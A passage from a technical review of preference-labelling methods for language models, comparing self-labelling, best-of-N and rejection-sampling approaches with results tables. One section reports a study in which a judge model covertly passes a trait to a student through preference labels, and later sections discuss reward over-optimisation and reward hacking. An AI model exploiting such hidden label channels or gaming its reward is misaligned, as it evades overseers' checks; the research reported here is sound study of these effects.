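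The paper tested both methods with 1% and 10% of UltraFeedback's labels, and on Mistral also with all of them. SPA ran for two rounds on the larger models and one on Phi-2. SSPO also trained on the 20,786 unpaired responses from UltraChat, a dataset of instructional conversations. Each cell gives SPA's result, then SSPO's.

| Model | Labelled pairs | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | MT-Bench |
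|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 611 (1%) | 18.2% / 26.7% | 15.6% / 18.1% | 7.7 / 7.7 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 6,113 (10%) | 19.1% / 30.0% | 18.7% / 20.7% | 7.8 / 7.7 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 61,135 (100%) | 26.2% / 32.4% | 19.3% / 21.0% | 7.7 / 7.8 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 611 (1%) | 13.4% / 14.8% | 15.3% / 16.0% | 7.9 / 8.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 6,113 (10%) | 14.5% / 20.7% | 15.6% / 20.8% | 8.1 / 7.9 |

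On Phi-2, SSPO's raw win rate was 4.1% with 1% of the labels and 4.3% with 10%, compared with 2.6% and 3.1% for SPA. Both methods scored 6.3 on MT-Bench.

SSPO's pseudo-labels explain very little of its lead over SPA on Mistral. In an appendix, the SSPO paper combines DPO on the labelled pairs with supervised fine-tuning on the same UltraChat responses, treating them all as good. This reached 26.5% with 1% of the labels and 29.5% with 10%, so sorting the responses into good and bad added only 0.2 and 0.5 points. Almost all of SSPO's 8.5-point lead at 1% therefore remains when plain fine-tuning replaces the pseudo-labels. SPA never trained on those responses, and a fairer test would give it the same supervised training before its first round.

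Kim and colleagues measured Llama 3 8B Instruct at 21.4% before they trained it, which is higher than every Llama result in the table. The starting checkpoints or the evaluation may differ, but SSPO's 20.7% is hard to interpret as an improvement on the publicly released model. With 1% of the labels, SSRM scored slightly higher than SSPO on Llama (14.9% to 14.8%).

In tests on medical and business data, SSPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than the alternatives with the Llama-based models. With a Mistral-based medical model and 1% of the labels, plain DPO had the highest rate, 8.7%.

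The paper reports training time only for SSPO. One pass over the data with 1% of the labels took 1.3 hours for Phi-2, 2.7 for Mistral and 2.6 for Llama on two A6000 graphics processors. With 10% of the labels, it took 2.2, 5.4 and 4.4 hours. The 1% Mistral run made two passes, which comes to about 5 processor-hours per 10,000 unpaired responses. Kim and colleagues' figures for SPA imply 20 to 24 processor-hours per 10,000 prompts, including sampling. The training set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough, but SSPO clearly saves the time SPA spends generating responses.

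### Labels from two existing models

The implicit reward compares a model after preference training with the same model before it. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Dr. SoW*, ask whether other pairs of models would do as well. The method's name stands for "density ratio of strong over weak", and its reward is

$$r(x,y) = \log \pi_S(y \mid x) - \log \pi_W(y \mid x).$$

$S$ is the stronger model and $W$ is the weaker one. Both come from the same family, and neither has to be the model being trained. A team can download two open models and use them to label responses without collecting its own preferences.

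Xu and colleagues tried 221 pairs of models on RewardBench, a set of response pairs that people have verified. The labels tended to be more accurate when the two models' Arena-Hard scores were further apart, and were close to chance when the scores were almost equal. When they trained a model by DPO over several rounds, comparing it with its SFT or base version gave better labels than comparing it with the previous round's policy. This supports SPA's choice of the SFT model as the reference.

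A wider gap isn't always better, though. One DPO-trained Mistral model scored 77.2 against its SFT predecessor but only 71.9 against the weaker base model. When prompted to act as a judge, the same model scored 50.0, which is no better than guessing, so its probabilities contained information about quality that its written verdicts did not.

Adding instructions and examples for each kind of prompt, such as safety or coding, raised the score from 77.2 to 82.6. Xu and colleagues then used the labels to train Llama 3 8B Instruct, sampling 32 responses per prompt:

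| Source of labels | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.9% | 22.6% | 22.3% |
| SFT over base | 23.3% | 21.3% | 23.5% |
| DPO over SFT | 39.9% | 40.1% | 34.6% |
| DPO over SFT, with instructions | 40.7% | 46.1% | 37.4% |
| ArmoRM, a trained reward model | 55.2% | 48.2% | 30.6% |

Dr. SoW needs no new human labels, but the strong model in the successful pairings had already gone through preference training, so the method still relied on earlier preference data. When neither model had gone through preference training, the labels hardly helped, although with instructions that pairing reached 27.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 30.4% on Arena-Hard. ArmoRM's labels gave a much better length-controlled win rate than Dr. SoW's. Dr. SoW's lead on Arena-Hard may be partly due to length, since its answers there were about a third longer.

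### How label errors build up

Random errors do limited damage. If a judge mislabels a random 30% of 10,000 pairs, 7,000 labels are still correct, and training on all 10,000 moves the policy in the right direction. Systematic errors do not cancel out. A judge that favours a confident tone pushes the policy towards confidence on every pair where tone decides the label. If the policy is also the judge, the next round starts with more confident answers, and the judge may favour them more strongly.

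Length is the best-documented case. The 1,031-character gap in DICE's first round came from the policy's own labels, whereas UltraFeedback's chosen and rejected responses have similar lengths. Chen and colleagues measured the effect on Zephyr, which started at a length-controlled win rate of 12.69% and a raw rate of 10.71%. These are the results after one round:

| Replayed pairs | Length penalty α | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average answer, characters |
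|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.32% | 15.37% | 2,570 |
| None | 0.023 | 18.88% | 19.31% | 2,109 |
| None | 0.046 | 14.40% | 9.08% | 876 |
| Half | 0 | 15.92% | 19.08% | 2,600 |
| Half | 0.023 | 19.03% | 17.67% | 1,848 |
| Half | 0.046 | 14.91% | 10.80% | 1,185 |

Without either remedy, self-labelling improved the length-controlled rate by only 0.6 points and did worse than the prompted self-judge. The penalty added 5.6 points, but doubling it undid most of the benefit. Kim and colleagues did not have the same success with the length penalty they added to SPA. DICE's method of setting α may explain the difference, because it removes the average length gap from the training pairs.

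Replay added 2.6 points without the length penalty but only 0.15 with it. Over two rounds, Zephyr did best with an even mix of old and new pairs. Chen and colleagues argue that a policy trained only on its own labels keeps reinforcing its existing preferences. Training on old pairs alone did not solve this problem, and the result dropped to 4.96%.

SeRA's remedy is to average the implicit reward over two rounds, so that a quirk of the latest policy has less influence. In the experiments this affects only the third and final round, where

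$$r_3(x,y) = 0.7\,\log\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + 0.3\,\log\frac{\pi_1(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The policy $\pi_1$ has trained only on the original labelled pairs. If that training lowered a response's log-ratio by 2 and the latest round raised it by 3, the average is 1.5, with weights of 0.3 on the original training and 0.7 on the latest round. Ko and colleagues report that averaging helped consistently. SPA compares the policy with the SFT model, which amounts to adding the two log-ratios with equal weights and gives the original labels relatively more influence.

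SSRM's confidence threshold had mixed results in the SSPO paper's tests. With 1% of the labels, SSRM did worse than plain DPO on Mistral (14.9% against 17.0%) and better on Llama (14.9% against 12.1%). A threshold removes only the errors that a model is unsure about, so it can miss confident errors caused by a learned bias.

SSPO's gradual shift from labelled to pseudo-labelled data helped slightly. Giving the two equal weight throughout lowered Mistral's length-controlled rate by 0.7 points at both label shares. The paper also claims that SSPO tolerates wrong labels, based on a toy task in which the shorter of two words is the right choice. But SSPO still chose correctly 75.7% of the time after the researchers reversed half of its ten labels. Labels that are wrong half the time give no information about the right answer, so that accuracy must have come from something other than the labels.

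All these remedies are incomplete, because a penalty can correct only a bias that somebody has thought to measure, and replay can correct only what the old labels cover. A length penalty, for example, does not target the falling agreement on honesty and harmlessness that Kim, Yoon and colleagues measured.

### Hidden signals in preference labels

A judge can also pass on a trait unrelated to the responses it compares. Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that a model trained on number sequences written by another model can pick up that model's liking for an animal. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge's choices alone can have the same effect.

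They used two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, one as the student and one as the judge. The student had no special instructions and wrote five continuations of each number sequence. The judge scored every continuation $y$ twice, once with a neutral system prompt and once with a prompt telling it that it loves, for example, cats:

$$\Delta s(y) = \log \pi_{\text{judge}}(y \mid x, \text{loves cats}) - \log \pi_{\text{judge}}(y \mid x, \text{neutral}).$$

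Magistrali and colleagues used the continuation with the highest difference as the chosen response and the one with the lowest as the rejected response. They then trained one student on these pairs and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped. They used 30,000 pairs for DPO and 10,000 examples for SFT, where the normal student trained on the chosen continuations and the swapped student on the rejected ones. Finally, they asked each student 50 versions of a multiple-choice question about its favourite animal and recorded the probability of every answer.

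The table shows the final gap between the normal and swapped students' preference for the target animal. The paper doesn't give the unit, so the numbers are most useful for comparing conditions. In the second round, each student generated new sequences for the judge.

| Training | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, round 1 | 1.22 | 2.26 | 1.35 |
| SFT, round 2 | 1.92 | 3.72 | 1.92 |
| DPO, round 1 | 13.34 | 13.24 | 1.36 |
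| DPO, round 2 | 8.24 | 9.58 | 0.18 |

After one round of DPO, the normal student gave the target a higher probability than the swapped student did on 82% of the questions for cats, 96% for lions and 52% for pandas, the last being close to chance. According to the abstract, the traits strengthen over repeated rounds, but this held only for SFT. With DPO, the effect weakened for all three animals.

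The channel could carry up to 4.3 bits per pair, rather than the single bit per comparison that Magistrali and colleagues describe. The judge determined which two of the five continuations formed the pair as well as which one was preferred, and there are 20 ways to pick a chosen and a rejected response from five. The margins of error cover variation between questions but not between training runs. Using the same model as student and judge probably made the transfer easier.

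The experiment still matters for the methods above because $\Delta s$ has the same form as their rewards. SPA, DICE, SeRA and Dr. SoW all label responses by how much more likely one version of a model is to write them than another. Any difference between the two versions can affect the labels, whether or not it concerns quality.

A judge that gives its verdict in words seems to transmit less of its bias. Magistrali and colleagues asked the judge which of two continuations better matched its "inner preferences" and read the answer from the probabilities of the two options. With the bias only in the system prompt, the normal student beat the swapped one on 0% of the questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. A rate of 0% is a consistent effect in the wrong direction, so these results aren't evidence that the labels were harmless. When the judge had the biased prompt and had also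 been trained on the biased number sequences, the rates were 2%, 84% and 62%.

The study tested no remedy. A length penalty would not target such a signal, and mixing in labels from an unbiased source might only dilute it. Using a judge from a different model family is more promising, since Cloud and colleagues found stronger transfer when both models shared an architecture. Magistrali and colleagues leave that test to future work.

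## Rejection sampling from the model

Self-labelling methods derive labels from the probabilities of the policy or related models. Rejection sampling instead uses a separate reward model to select among many samples. This takes more computation, but a reward model trained on human judgements can add information about quality that the policy lacks.

### Best-of-N fine-tuning

The simplest version produces no preference pairs. Lambert describes these steps:

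1. Sample N responses to each prompt from the current model.
2. Score every response with a reward model.
3. Keep the response with the highest score.
4. Fine-tune the model on the kept responses, with the same loss as in SFT.

Lambert reports that successful versions of rejection sampling have used 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt. A team can keep the best response to each prompt or the highest-scoring responses in the whole batch, whichever prompts they answer. In Lambert's example, five prompts have four scored responses each, and the best scores are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Choosing per prompt keeps those five responses. Choosing the top five overall keeps 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, which includes two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth. Choosing overall drops prompts that the model handles badly, but it assumes that scores are comparable across prompts, which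 Bradley-Terry training doesn't guarantee.

*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) turned the procedure into a loop in which each fine-tuned model generates the next batch of samples. Sampling, scoring and training are separate stages, so only one model has to be in memory at a time, whereas PPO typically needs four. An optional version subtracts a penalty from the reward when a response has become more likely than it was under the initial model. *ReST* (Gulcehre and colleagues, 2023) keeps every response above a reward threshold, so a prompt can contribute several.

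Meta used best-of-N for its Llama models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), it was the only method in the early rounds of preference training, and later rounds added PPO on top. Only the largest, 70-billion-parameter model generated samples. The smaller models trained on its selected responses, which were therefore off-policy for them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a typical N of 10 to 30, with samples usually from the best model of the previous round.

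In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert still calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods in preference fine-tuning. Developers now use it at more stages of training. *LLM Post-Training* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, describes developers who sample from a model after reinforcement learning, filter the results and mix them with other data, often for a total of about 800,000 examples. Researchers also use the method in experiments, as *VerifyBench* (2025) did with Llama 3.1 8B. Developers publish few details about current commercial models, so it is harder to tell which of them use it. Lambert adds that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques to select an answer for the user without changing the model.

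### How far best-of-N moves the model

Choosing the best of N samples changes the distribution of responses, and the KL divergence from the original model has a simple upper bound:

$$D_{\text{KL}} \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

where log is the natural logarithm. To see where this comes from, let $u$ be the share of the original model's responses that score below a given response. For a single random sample, $u$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For the best of N samples its density is $N u^{N-1}$, so the divergence is the average of $\log(N u^{N-1})$ over the selected responses. The average of $\log u$ is $-1/N$, which gives $\log N - (N-1)/N$. Only the ranking of the responses matters, so the result is the same for any prompt and any reward model.

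*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula, which many papers treated as exact, is an upper bound on the divergence. Suppose a model can give only two answers, each with 50% probability, and the reward model prefers one of them. With N = 8, the preferred answer is selected 99.6% of the time. The true divergence is 0.67, while the formula gives 1.20. At N = 64, the true divergence is still below 0.70, but the formula gives 3.17. The formula is accurate when the N samples are very unlikely to include duplicates, which is usual for long responses.

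Beirami and colleagues also show that the selected response beats a fresh sample from the original model at most N/(N+1) of the time. The fresh sample brings the total to N+1 responses, each equally likely to be the best.

| N | KL bound | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 88.9% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

Going from 8 samples to 64 raises the possible win rate by less than 10 points but more than doubles the divergence bound. The same reward model selects the responses and judges the wins, so these win rates do not measure how often a person would agree.

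The bound applies to the selection procedure, but a model fine-tuned on the selected responses may end up closer to the original model or further away. The effect of selection also compounds over repeated rounds. If fine-tuning reproduced best-of-8 exactly, a second round with the same reward model would be equivalent to best-of-64 from the original model, and a third to best-of-512.

### The acceptance rule of statistical rejection sampling

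Liu and colleagues criticise best-of-N for relying too heavily on the reward model without regularisation. This is a little unfair, since by the KL bound a small N also limits how far the selection can move. But N controls this only indirectly, and best-of-N discards every response except the winner, including some that scored almost as well. Liu and colleagues' method, Statistical Rejection Sampling Optimization (RSO), instead tries to draw samples from the optimal policy $\pi^*$, which reweights each response's probability under the SFT model by $e^{r/\beta}$.

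The reward model in Liu and colleagues' experiments compares two responses and gives the probability that the first is better. To turn these comparisons into scores, they sample one baseline response to each prompt from the SFT model and give it a reward of 0. If the reward model gives another response an 88% chance of beating the baseline, that response's reward is log(0.88/0.12), or about 2.

The procedure for one prompt is as follows:

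1. Sample 64 candidate responses from the SFT model and score each against the baseline.
2. Find $r_{\max}$, the highest reward among the candidates not yet accepted.
3. Go through those candidates and accept each one with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$.
4. Remove the accepted candidates from the pool and repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 8 accepted samples.
5. Divide the 8 into four pairs and have the reward model compare the two responses in each pair.

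The rule in step 3 follows from textbook rejection sampling, which draws from a distribution that is easy to sample in order to imitate one that is not. Choose a number $M$ large enough that $M\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is at least $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ for every response. Then sample from the SFT model and accept each response with probability

$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{M\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}.$$

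Multiplying $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ by this fraction gives $\pi^*/M$, the probability of drawing a given response and then accepting it. Since $M$ is the same for every response, the accepted samples follow $\pi^*$.

The formula for $\pi^*$ makes the fraction easy to compute. The ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ equals $e^{r/\beta}/Z(x)$, and its largest value is $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}/Z(x)$. That is also the smallest $M$ that works. Dividing the first by the second cancels the intractable $Z(x)$ and leaves

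$$P(\text{accept } y) = e^{(r(x,y) - r_{\max})/\beta}.$$

The table covers four hypothetical responses, with rewards of 2, 1.5, 1 and 0, that the SFT model is equally likely to write. It gives each response's probability of being accepted when drawn and its share of the accepted samples over many draws.

| Reward | Accepted, β = 0.5 | Share, β = 0.5 | Accepted, β = 5 | Share, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
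| 2 | 1.00 | 66% | 1.00 | 29% |
| 1.5 | 0.37 | 24% | 0.90 | 27% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 9% | 0.82 | 24% |
| 0 | 0.02 | 1% | 0.67 | 20% |

With a large β, the procedure accepts almost every response, so the accepted samples look like ordinary SFT samples. As β approaches 0, the exponent for every response below the maximum falls towards minus infinity and its chance of acceptance falls to zero, while the top response is still accepted with certainty. In this limit, the first pass gives exactly best-of-N, and eight passes give the top 8 of the 64 responses.

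In practice, the samples match $\pi^*$ only approximately. The true $r_{\max}$ is the reward of the best response the SFT model could write, but Liu and colleagues use the highest reward among 64 sampled responses. They also draw without replacement. If the first pass accepts only the response with reward 2, the maximum drops to 1.5, and at β = 0.5 the other three now have acceptance probabilities of 1, 0.37 and 0.05. Lowering the maximum lets in weaker responses more often than sampling from $\pi^*$ would, but it keeps the procedure from stalling. If one response scored 10 and the rest about 0, the fixed-maximum rule would accept each of the others about twice in a billion draws.

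### Both responses in a pair are accepted samples

Both responses in each pair are accepted samples, and the one that loses the comparison becomes the rejected response. The 56 discarded samples are not used in any pair. If the responses with rewards of 2 and 1.5 are paired, the second is likely to be the rejected response, even though its reward implies an 82% chance of beating the SFT baseline. The policy therefore learns mainly from differences between fairly good answers, unlike in methods that pair the best sample with the worst.

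The reward model's scores determine which samples are accepted and then which response in each pair is labelled as chosen. If the model scores confident but wrong answers too highly, they are more likely to enter the pairs and to be labelled as chosen.

DPO theory uses one β for both the target policy and the loss. Liu and colleagues use 0.5 for sampling and 0.05 in the loss, where they call it γ. They chose both values by tuning. If DPO fitted the rewards exactly, a reward gap of 1 would produce a log-ratio gap of 20, compared with 2 in the distribution they sample from. The samples are therefore closer than SFT samples to the policy that the loss is meant to produce, but they do not come from that policy.

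### Results on summaries and dialogue

Liu and colleagues tested RSO on summarising Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), with 93,000 human preferences for training, and on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue data. The policy was T5-large, with 770 million parameters, and the reward model was T5-XXL, with 11 billion.

They compared the existing human-labelled pairs, whose responses came from a mixture of other models, with pairs sampled directly from the SFT model and with rejection-sampled pairs. The reward model, trained on the existing pairs, labelled both sampled kinds, so no method received new human judgements. They also ran one round each of RAFT and ReST, which train only on good responses.

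The table gives win rates from three judges against the example responses used for SFT. The first judge is the reward model that labelled the pairs. The second is a "gold" reward model, PaLM 2-S, trained on the same human preferences. The third is PaLM 2-L, a language model prompted with a few examples. All the rows based on pairs use the DPO loss.

| Training data | TL;DR: reward model | TL;DR: gold | TL;DR: PaLM 2-L | Dialogue: reward model | Dialogue: gold | Dialogue: PaLM 2-L |
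|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReST | 49.0% | 46.2% | 34.4% | 43.5% | 30.3% | 15.6% |
| RAFT | 74.8% | 68.5% | 53.8% | 58.2% | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Existing human-labelled pairs | 84.4% | 76.1% | 67.7% | 51.6% | 36.1% | 24.0% |
| SFT-model pairs | 88.6% | 78.1% | 69.0% | 85.1% | 58.7% | 39.6% |
| Rejection-sampled pairs | 92.4% | 82.2% | 71.9% | 86.9% | 59.2% | 41.0% |

Every judge ranked rejection-sampled pairs first. With two other loss functions, the PaLM 2-L judge ranked the three kinds of pairs in the same order on both tasks. But most of the improvement on dialogue came from replacing the existing pairs with SFT-model pairs, which added 15.6 points on the PaLM 2-L judge. Rejection sampling then added 1.4. On summaries, switching to SFT-model pairs added 1.3 points and rejection sampling added another 2.8.

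The first step also changed several things at once. The new responses were on-policy, a model rather than people labelled them, the prompts came from the SFT training set, and each prompt supplied four pairs. The experiment can't show which change mattered most. The comparison between the two kinds of sampled data is cleaner because they share the same prompts and labeller.

RAFT and ReST may look worse here than in normal use, since both can run for several rounds. But RAFT chose from the same 64 samples per prompt as RSO, and training on only the best sample did much worse than training on pairs.

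Liu and colleagues also tried transferring Reddit preferences to news articles. They trained on those preferences with prompts from CNN and Daily Mail articles, without using the articles' reference summaries. The PaLM 2-L win rate was 37.4% with existing pairs, 38.6% with SFT-model pairs and 39.7% with rejection-sampled pairs.

### Changing β, the tournament and the model size

On TL;DR, Liu and colleagues tried β values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 for sampling, and 0.5 did best when evaluated with the reward model itself. This is some evidence against always taking the top responses (β = 0), because that setting should have the advantage when the same reward model is used for evaluation. One possible reason is that the top 8 of 64 samples differ too little in quality for comparisons between them to be very useful for training.

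They also varied the number of samples and whether they took pairs from only the first round of a tournament or from all rounds. The full tournament gives more pairs with high-scoring responses.

| Samples used for pairs | Pairing | Pairs per prompt | Reward model | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 from the SFT model | First round | 4 | 88.6% | 68.5% |
| 8 from the SFT model | Tournament | 7 | 90.7% | 68.6% |
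| 64 from the SFT model | First round | 32 | 88.9% | 68.8% |
| 64 from the SFT model | Tournament | 63 | 91.1% | 71.1% |
| 8 accepted out of 64 | First round | 4 | 92.4% | 71.9% |
| 8 accepted out of 64 | Tournament | 7 | 93.4% | 71.7% |

Using all 64 samples in first-round pairs barely helped, so RSO's advantage doesn't come just from drawing more samples. A full tournament among all 64 reached 71.1%, only 0.8 points below RSO. Both schemes sample 64 responses and need 60 to 70 comparisons, so the tournament is the closest match to RSO in the compute needed to build pairs. The first row appears to describe the same model as the SFT-model row in the earlier table, where it scored 69.0%, so a half-point difference may be evaluation noise. RSO uses 4 pairs per prompt instead of 63, which reduces training compute.

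For a larger policy, Liu and colleagues trained T5-XXL, which is as large as the reward model. These are its PaLM 2-L win rates:

| Training data | TL;DR | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Existing human-labelled pairs | 85.0% | 52.8% |
| SFT-model pairs | 85.7% | 66.8% |
| Rejection-sampled pairs | 86.0% | 70.3% |

With the larger policy, the order stayed the same, but the benefit of rejection sampling over SFT-model pairs shrank to 0.3 points on summaries and grew to 3.5 on dialogue. With the small policy, the benefit had been larger on summaries than on dialogue, so these results don't show which kind of task suits the method better.

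### What human raters preferred

The human evaluation ranked the models differently on summaries. Liu and colleagues showed raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk three anonymous responses in random order, one from each model. Three raters scored every response in each set from 1 to 5 and picked the best. The percentages below are based on majority votes and leave out cases without a favourite.

| Training data, DPO loss | TL;DR: preferred | TL;DR: quality | Dialogue: preferred | Dialogue: quality |
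|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing human-labelled pairs | 21% | 3.84 | 15% | 3.04 |
| SFT-model pairs | 10% | 3.74 | 22% | 3.21 |
| Rejection-sampled pairs | 48% | 4.02 | 31% | 3.37 |

On TL;DR, all three automatic judges ranked the model trained on SFT-model pairs above the one trained on existing pairs, but raters chose it only half as often. The result was almost the same with a different loss function, where raters chose the model trained on SFT-model pairs 11% of the time and the other model 21%.

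Vote-splitting might explain part of this. If the two models trained on sampled pairs wrote similar summaries and the rejection-sampled one was usually a little better, it would take most of the votes that the other could have won. But the model trained on SFT-model pairs also came last in the quality scores, where raters didn't have to choose between summaries. Its lead in the automatic evaluations was small, and the first two judges were trained on the same human preferences, so they may share some mistakes. It is therefore doubtful that replacing human-labelled pairs with model-labelled SFT samples improved the summaries in any way that people noticed.

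The human results support rejection sampling more strongly than the PaLM 2-L scores do. It won on both tasks and with both loss functions tested. The human evaluation was small, with 47 raters and a median of 16 tasks each, but rejection sampling led by 48% to 21% on summaries, compared with the 4-point gap in the PaLM 2-L scores.

### Reward over-optimisation

A reward model only approximates human judgement, so choosing the response with the highest reward also favours responses that the model overrates. Suppose the true quality of responses and the errors in their scores both follow bell curves with the same variance. A response that scores 2 points above the mean is then expected to be only 1 point above the mean in true quality. Under these assumptions, stricter selection still improves quality, but by less than it raises the scores.

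Real reward models can do worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured true quality with a large "gold" reward model and used its verdicts to train smaller ones. When they selected responses with a smaller model, the gold reward first rose and then fell. This is reward over-optimisation. For best-of-N, the gold reward followed

$$R(d) = d(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}},$$

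where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The researchers chose this curve from data up to N = 1,000, then confirmed it up to 60,000. Its peak is at $d = a/2b$. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the peak would be at about 150 samples:

| N | KL divergence | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

In this example, going from 8 to 64 samples helps, but going much further does harm. The reward model's score would keep rising, so a team that watched only that score would miss the harm.

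Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more training comparisons gave higher gold rewards. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Larger policies gained less from selection but over-optimised at about the same divergence. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty acted much like stopping training early, and it did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence.

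Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examine how much the amount of preference data matters. They labelled up to 300,000 comparisons with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, their theory predicts that the achievable gain grows roughly as

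$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}.$$

Increasing the number of samples $K$ stops helping once $K$ exceeds roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons $M$. Adding comparisons doesn't help if the selection is too mild to benefit from them. Increasing $M$ 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%, from 2.5 to 3.6.

Aouad and colleagues tested the data half of the formula by drawing 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recording the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached at any N. The predicted curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation in this peak. For the smallest reward model, however, plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth.

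They repeated the test with responses weighted by the exponential of their reward, the distribution that statistical rejection sampling aims for. The peak grew in the same way. RSO's softer selection therefore does not remove the limit set by the preference data, and a team has to tune β just as it would N. Both studies used models as the gold standard and did not test human preferences.

Liu and colleagues' results show a milder form of the problem. On summaries, replacing existing pairs with rejection-sampled pairs raised the win rate by 8.0 points according to the reward model that labelled the data, 6.1 according to the gold model and 4.1 according to PaLM 2-L. Another loss function scored even higher with the labelling model (93.4%) but lower with PaLM 2-L (69.3%), which Liu and colleagues take as a sign of reward hacking.

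Training with DPO on the finished pairs can cause further over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that as DPO and similar methods move a policy away from its reference model, win rates judged by GPT-4 follow the same kind of curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning. Correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

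### The cost of sampling and scoring

RSO samples 64 responses per prompt, then makes 63 comparisons with the baseline and four more to label the pairs. For the 117,000 prompts in the TL;DR fine-tuning set, that comes to about 7.5 million responses and 7.8 million comparisons. At the price Raghavendra and colleagues paid for GPT-4o labels, the comparisons alone would cost about $8,600. A team that runs its own reward model pays only for computing time.

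Liu and colleagues report that sampling and ranking took less than 10% of the total training time. Both steps run in parallel across many machines and happen only once, while training may pass over the data several times. The reward model also generates just one token per comparison. The experiment used short summaries, so the share would probably be higher for long answers. The Llama 3 team more than doubled its sampling throughput with PagedAttention, which manages memory more efficiently during generation.

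A stricter β changes which candidates enter the pairs but does not add to the cost, because the pool stays at 64. A larger pool costs proportionally more, and the gains shrink as N grows, so a team may get more from spending the money on more prompts or a better reward model.

### When every sample is poor

The acceptance rule compares each response with the best one in the pool, so rewards of −4, −4.5, −5 and −6 give the same probabilities as 2, 1.5, 1 and 0. Each pass accepts at least one sample, so the procedure always returns eight samples, however bad they are. The chosen response of a pair may then be wrong. This is a bigger problem for best-of-N fine-tuning, which trains the model directly to imitate the best response, even in a bad set.

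Drawing more samples helps only if the model sometimes gets the answer right. The table shows the chance that a pool contains at least one good response.

| Share of good responses from the model | 8 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |

Even a pool with one good response helps only if the reward model recognises it.

A minimum reward could filter out prompts for which every response is poor, but it would not work reliably with the scores that Liu and colleagues use. Those scores compare each response with a sample from the SFT model for the same prompt, so a reward of 2 means that the response is probably better than that sample. If the sample is terrible, the response may still be poor. The filter would be more useful with checkable answers or a reward model that has a meaningful absolute scale.

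Another remedy is to sample from a stronger model, as Meta did for the smaller versions of Llama 2. This can supply good responses that the policy would never produce, but it makes the data off-policy.

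## Choosing which sampled responses become the pair

After a reward model scores N responses to a prompt, a team must choose two to train on. The usual rule, West-of-N, pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that five samples per prompt are enough for significant gains with this rule. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes using it with four samples per prompt.

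### Three rules on one set of rewards

Suppose eight responses to a prompt have these invented rewards and lengths:

| Response | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 8.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Length in tokens | 520 | 480 | 430 | 450 | 300 | 390 | 360 | 90 |

The mean reward μ is 5 and the standard deviation σ is about 2, so μ − 2σ is about 1. Response A is the chosen response under every rule below.

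| Rule for the rejected response | Rejected response | Gap in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | H | 7.0 |
| Random other | Any of the seven, with an average reward of 4.6 | 3.4 on average |
| Nearest to μ − 2σ | H | 7.0 |
| Lowest of five random samples | H (63%), G (27%), F (9%) or E (2%) | 5.9 on average |

The first and third rules pick the same response here, as they always do with ten or fewer samples. For the second-lowest response to be nearer to μ − 2σ than the lowest, the distances of the two lowest rewards below the mean would have to add up to more than 4σ. In such a small set, two rewards that low would raise σ so much that their combined distance could not exceed 4σ.

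The rules pick different responses in larger pools. If 200 rewards followed a bell curve with the same mean and spread, the highest would be about 10.4 and the lowest about −0.4, but the third rule would still pick a response with a reward near 1.

### Why the lowest response fails in a large pool

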